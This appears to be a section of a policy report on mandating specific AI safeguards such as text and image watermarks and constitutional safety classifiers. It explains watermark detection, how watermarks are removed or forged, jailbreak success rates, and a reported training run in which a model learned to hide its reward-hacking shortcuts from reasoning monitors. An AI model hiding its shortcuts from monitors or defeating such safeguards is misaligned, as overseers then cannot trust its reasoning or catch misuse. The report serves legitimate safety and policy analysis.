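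A handful of cases can't show how often required methods keep out better ones. Writers tend to study rules that caused trouble, so well-known examples probably make lock-in look more common than it is. But a successor that nobody developed leaves no record, which makes lock-in look less common. These examples also leave out requirements that turned out to be harmful in themselves.

Strict rules also don't always lead to the inventions they require. A paper hosted by the National Academies cites California's 1990 zero-emission car requirement, which the state had to scale back because carmakers couldn't build the cars at a reasonable price.

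The cases also concern physical products that people replace slowly. A power plant runs for decades, so a change in the law takes years to affect most of the equipment in use. A company can replace software much sooner, which should weaken market lock-in. But nine years of rulemaking would do more harm in a field where a better method might appear every year.

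## What changes when a method's weaknesses are still being found

Macrovision was a mature product when Congress wrote it into law. The company had sold it for 13 years, and its president expected no material changes to the signals. Anyone could check whether it worked by copying a protected tape and watching the copy. AI watermarks and safety classifiers are at a much earlier stage. Researchers keep finding ways to defeat them, and developers sometimes replace a whole design within a year.

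### How reliable watermarks are

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a simple text watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each word, software divides the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, in a way that depends on the previous word, and makes the green words somewhat more likely. The detector repeats the division and counts the green words. In *T* words of unmarked text, about half should be green by chance. If *g* is the number of green words, the detector calculates

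*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

and reports a watermark if *z* is above 4. Unmarked text gets that far only about 3 times in 100,000. A 200-word passage needs at least 129 green words, and about 98 percent of the marked passages of that length in the researchers' tests had enough.

In a text of 16 words or fewer, however, *z* can't exceed 4 even if every word is green. A law that required this watermark in every AI-written message would therefore require it in many messages where it is useless. The watermark is also weaker in factual writing, where the model has fewer words to choose from.

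Pictures have more room for a watermark. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez et al., 2023) reported that its detector recognized more than 90 percent of marked pictures after cropping removed nine-tenths of the image, with a false positive rate below one in a million. That is a very good result, but a platform checking a billion unmarked pictures a day could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of them. Neither watermark adds much computation to generating content.

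Those figures describe ordinary use and editing, but deliberate attacks are harder to resist. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review advised by experts from 30 countries, found that people can remove, forge or degrade these signals by fairly simple means, and that defenses lag behind attackers. A forged signal could make a genuine photograph look synthetic, so a law that treated the signal as proof could harm an honest photographer.

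The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the full assessment that followed in February, still judged watermarks and metadata useful, but found that best practices for technical safeguards are "not yet established" and that developers' approaches vary widely. In line with this, NIST and the drafters of Europe's code both favored combining techniques.

### A classifier and its successor

Anthropic has published figures for two generations of the same safety classifier, a year apart. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get past a model's safeguards on most questions about a dangerous subject. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution, and had an AI model generate thousands of examples from it. They trained two classifiers on the examples. One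 read the user's request, and the other read the reply as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through.

The company offered up to $15,000 to people who could defeat a prototype. It invited 405 participants, who spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons. None got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, but the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. A more practical version blocked over 95 percent of the attacks in an automated test, compared with 14 percent for the model without classifiers. This version refused 0.38 percentage points more of real users' requests and used 23.7 percent more computing power. The 3,000 hours of testing were on the prototype, so they don't show how strong the practical version was.

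*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described a successor with a different structure. The successor's main classifier reads the reply together with the request, because some replies look harmless on their own. To save money, it examines only the roughly 5.5 percent of conversations that a cheaper check flags as suspicious.

That cheaper check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model has already calculated while writing its reply. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. For suspicious conversations, the system combines the two scores:

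final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining the probe with the classifier works well because they tend to make different mistakes. Two separate classifiers shared more of their mistakes.

| | Earlier design | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost, with the earlier design as 100 | 100 | 3.5 |
| Share of real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Serious flaws found per million attempts | 18.7 | 5 |

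The earlier design in this comparison is Anthropic's updated version of the 2025 one, which is why it refused less. Most real requests are harmless, so the refusal rate is a fair guide to wrongful refusals. Out of a million requests, the successor would refuse about 500 and the earlier design about 730. If the earlier design still added 23.7 percent to the cost of running a model, the successor would add less than 1 percent.

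The cost saving is much better established than the gain in protection. Testers found one serious flaw in the successor in about 198,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design. If the two were equally strong, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in the successor's favor about 15 percent of the time. The evidence is stronger with the addition of two intermediate versions that also read requests and replies together. The three newer systems had eight serious flaws in 993,000 attempts, and chance would produce that difference from the earlier design less than 5 percent of the time. However, the test questions and rewards changed between rounds, and expert testers outside the main program found universal jailbreaks for one of the intermediate versions.

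### What a law naming the first version would have fixed

If Congress had required the first version in January 2025 and given companies 18 months to comply, as it gave the makers of VHS recorders, the requirement would have taken effect in July 2026. Six months earlier, Anthropic had described a successor that used about one-thirtieth as much computing power.

The effect would have depended on how precisely the law described the method. If it had required "one classifier for requests and another for replies", the successor would not have complied. Anthropic would have had to run the old pair alongside the new system, raising relative compute from 3.5 to 103.5, and the old pair would have kept refusing harmless requests that the new system allowed. If the law had required "classifiers trained on examples generated from written rules", the successor would probably have qualified.

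Even with a broader description, each developer would have to train its own probe, and train it again for each new model, because a probe works on the internal calculations of one particular model. A recorder maker could build in a response to Macrovision's signal because the signal was the same everywhere. If a law required AI companies to follow Anthropic's method, their safeguards would still differ, and an inspector would have to test each one.

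According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic both use a first filter that takes little compute, but OpenAI's looks for dangerous subjects and Anthropic's looks for attempts to get past the safeguards. A legislature that named either design in a 2025 law would have chosen it before anyone had much evidence about which was better.

### A penalty that taught a model to hide its shortcuts

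A required method can also make things worse, even if it seemed sensible when lawmakers chose it. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. One common form of cheating is reward hacking, in which a model earns credit in training through a shortcut, such as altering a software test instead of fixing the program. An obvious remedy is to penalize the model whenever its reasoning mentions such a shortcut.

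Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that applied such a penalty by accident. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Features of its answers that suggest reward hacking became 26 percent more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

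The run was small and didn't contribute to any product. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence of the cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google avoids penalizing what its models write in their reasoning.

Early evidence could easily have persuaded a legislature to require such a penalty. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that using a monitor of models' reasoning in training made them more capable and better behaved when the training pressure was light, but that heavier pressure taught them to hide their intentions. An official who tested compliance by counting suspicious passages would have seen a 61 percent improvement in Google's run, even though the model had become harder to supervise.

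### Two rules that outlived their evidence

California's furniture rule shows how long a test can stay in force after researchers find that it measures the wrong thing. Technical Bulletin 117, which a state agency introduced in 1975, required the foam inside a sofa or chair to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds. Manufacturers could choose how to meet this requirement, and they mostly added flame-retardant chemicals. Many used the same foam in furniture they sold nationwide.

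In a real fire, however, the cover usually burns first and exposes the foam to a much larger flame than the one in the test. Studies in the 1980s and 1990s, including work by the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission, found that the treated foam gave little or no useful protection. Other studies linked some of the chemicals to hormone disruption and harm to child development. Chemical manufacturers lobbied against changing the rule. In 2013, California replaced the flame test with a test of whether a smoldering cigarette would ignite the furniture, which furniture makers could pass without adding flame retardants to the foam.

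The old test lasted 38 years, about 30 of them after the first contrary evidence, even though the rule stated a result and an agency could revise it without a vote in the legislature. This counts against some of the hopes for a more flexible law, because a bad test can keep a bad method in use about as effectively as a statute that names the method.

Compulsory password changes had a similar history. NIST's guidance from the early 2000s encouraged organizations to make people change their passwords regularly, and many required it every 90 days. In 2010, researchers at the University of North Carolina studied about 7,700 old accounts and found that someone who knew an earlier password could work out a later one within seconds for 41 percent of them, because people were making small, predictable changes. NIST advised against routine changes in 2017 and told organizations in 2025 that they must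 not require them.

Other rules took longer to change. The payment-card industry's 2022 security standard still required password changes every 90 days for accounts protected only by a password, unless the company continuously assessed the risk to each account. NIST had corrected its advice five years earlier, but it could not correct the contracts and company policies that had copied the old advice. AI rules that cite a particular version of a technical standard could likewise stay out of date after the standard is corrected.

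### How far AI differs from copy protection

One argument for treating AI safeguards differently is that attackers adapt. Film copiers adapted too, and firms such as Sima sold equipment that removed Macrovision's signal. But film copiers needed a physical device, whereas someone can share a new jailbreak worldwide as a few lines of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and calls the contest between developers and attackers a "cat and mouse" game.

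A safeguard that stops most single attempts can still fail against attackers who keep trying. Bengio and colleagues report that for leading models released up to mid-2025, sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten tries. If each try had an equal and independent chance of success, that chance would be only about 7 percent, because 0.93 to the tenth power is about 0.5. Attackers' success rates have fallen over time, and companies can suspend accounts that keep attacking, so a single figure from 2025 would be a poor basis for a permanent rule.

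AI companies can quickly update software on their own servers, which gives them an advantage over recorder makers. A law that forbids changes without approval takes away much of that advantage.

Failures of AI safety methods are also harder to see than Macrovision's. A studio could check whether Macrovision worked by buying a recorder and trying it. If a watermark detector misses a mark, the picture looks like any other. If a classifier lets a dangerous answer through, the company may learn of it only if someone reports it or uses the answer. Sometimes the test that would reveal a weakness doesn't exist yet. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes that reasoning less reliable for monitoring. The benchmark that showed this didn't exist when Google released the model.

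A single flaw in a common method would affect every company, but it is less clear that this makes the method dangerous. Suppose five companies use different classifiers, each with an independent 20 percent chance of a serious flaw in a given year. The chance that all five have one at once is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, compared with 20 percent if they share a classifier. However, someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one vulnerable system. The chance that at least one of the five has a flaw is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, so on these assumptions the shared classifier gives that person fewer opportunities.

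If a shared classifier attracts more attacks, its chance of a flaw could rise, but this attacker would do better against it only if that chance exceeded 67 percent. For chatbots that might harm children, the number of children exposed matters more than whether any gap exists, and the expected number is the same whether companies share a classifier or use different ones. A shared flaw would expose all of those children at once, though, which could be harder to manage. Variety clearly helps when one company uses several safeguards in sequence, because a dangerous request then has to get past them all. This is a stronger argument for requiring layers of protection than for requiring companies to differ from each other.

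The possible harm from AI is also more serious than lost film sales. This strengthens the case for acting early, but it also makes being stuck with a broken method more dangerous. Which consideration matters more depends on how quickly the law could change.

### Keeping the search for flaws legal

If every company has to use the same watermark, people need to be free to look for ways to defeat it. A ban on circumvention, like the one in U.S. copyright law, can hinder that search. Section 1201(a) bans breaking a measure that controls access to a work, as well as selling tools to do so. Section 1201(b), which Macrovision used against Sima, bans only the tools for defeating copy protection, so it doesn't stop researchers from defeating it for their own study.

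Subsection (g) makes an exception for encryption research. A researcher may break an access measure if they obtained the copy lawfully, the step is necessary for the research, and they first tried in good faith to get permission. The research must not infringe copyright or break other laws, such as computer fraud laws. A court must consider whether the researcher has suitable training or employment, whether the copyright owner received the findings, and whether publication was likely to advance knowledge or to help infringers.

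Subsection (j) allows security testing of a computer or network, but only if the owner or operator authorizes it. A court must consider whether the tester used the results solely to improve the owner's security and handled them in a way that didn't help anyone break the law.

Both exceptions leave gaps that would matter for AI marks. Subsection (g) defines encryption as scrambling and unscrambling information with mathematical formulas, a definition that does not cover a watermark hidden in a picture. Neither exception lifts the ban in section 1201(b) on tools for defeating copy controls. A researcher working alone could study Macrovision but might break the law by giving colleagues a device that removed it.

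The exceptions that the Librarian of Congress reviews every three years also apply only to the act of breaking an access measure. One has covered good-faith security research since 2015. In 2024 the Librarian declined to add an exception for research on bias and similar problems in generative AI. The Copyright Office had advised that the obstacles to this research came mainly from companies' terms of service and other causes outside section 1201.

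In 2000 a music industry group invited the public to try to defeat its proposed copy-protection technologies. Edward Felten, who later criticized the VEIL bill, and his team reported that they had beaten all four watermarks among them. The researchers planned to present their paper in April 2001 but withdrew it after the group warned that they could face action under the DMCA. They sued, the industry said it had never intended to take them to court, and they presented the work that August. The delay was only four months, but a less prominent team might have given up.

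AI law has few direct bans of this kind so far. China bans "maliciously" removing labels, and that word probably protects an honest researcher. But the measures have no express exception for research, and officials decide what counts as malicious. Signatories to Europe's code prohibit removal in their terms of service, so an outside researcher who tests a watermark could lose access to the system unless the company makes an exception.

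A lawmaker could avoid most of this by banning only removal intended to deceive. Publication needs more thought, because a detailed account of a flaw can help attackers before companies have fixed it. Computer security researchers often tell the company first and publish after an agreed period. A law could protect researchers who do this without letting the company veto publication.

### When a weak safeguard is worth requiring

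Supporters of early rules can accept all these weaknesses and still argue that imperfect protection is better than none. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, a model that refused 14 percent of attacks on its own stopped more than 95 percent with classifiers. Most people who ask for something dangerous are not expert attackers, so a filter with a known flaw may still stop many of them. A watermark that a determined forger can remove will still identify pictures from people who don't try to remove it.

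The argument is weaker if companies would have used the safeguard anyway. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with published frameworks for managing risks from their most advanced models. They also cite research finding that companies kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. A requirement helps most at companies without such a framework.

It also fails if the safeguard itself causes harm. California's treated foam put chemicals into people's homes, and password changes encouraged predictable passwords. The penalty in Google's training run concealed the behavior it was supposed to reduce. A classifier whose only flaw is that it misses some attacks is a much better candidate for an early law than a training method whose effects on the model nobody understands.

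### A flaw six months after the law takes effect

Suppose a researcher publishes a serious flaw in a required method six months after an AI law takes effect. Engineers need six months to build and test a replacement, legal approval takes another *L* months, and companies then need two months to install it. Companies would therefore rely on the flawed method for 8 + *L* months after the flaw is published.

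The legal delays in the table are assumptions based on earlier cases. NHTSA gave itself 30 days to decide on new headlamp bulbs, and Europe's AI Office will review its code at least every two years. California amended its AI Transparency Act about a year after passing it, while Congress took 13 years to drop the scrubber requirement.

| Type of requirement | Legal delay (*L*), in months | Months of reliance on the flawed method | Month when companies finish switching |
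|---|---|---|---|
| Result-based | 0 | 8 | 14 |
| Approved list, 30-day decisions | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| Approved list, reviewed every two years | 12 on average, 24 at most | 20 on average, 32 at most | 26 on average, 38 at most |
| Named method, quick amendment | 12 | 20 | 26 |
| Named method, slow amendment | 156 | 164 | 170 |

A list that is updated slowly does no better on average than a legislature that acts quickly. Starting early shortens the delay for both. If lawmakers begin work when the flaw appears rather than when a replacement is ready, an amendment that takes a year adds six months to the delay instead of twelve. The estimate of zero added delay for a result-based requirement assumes that the official test detects the flaw. If the flawed method still passes, as treated foam passed California's flame test, companies may have no legal reason to replace it.

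Suppose attackers make 100 dangerous requests a month. The flawed classifier now stops 50 of them, and the replacement would stop 90. Under an exclusive law, each month of legal delay lets through 40 requests that the replacement would have stopped. That adds up to 480 requests if the amendment takes one year and 6,240 if it takes 13 years. But if companies would have had no filter without the law, the flawed classifier still stops 50 requests a month that they would have let through. If the companies are the same size and, without the law, would either switch to the replacement or have no filter, the law does net harm during the delay only if more than five-ninths of them would have switched.

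Under an additive law, companies can install the replacement in month 14, but they have to keep the flawed classifier running beside it. Those that can afford both spend more money without losing protection.
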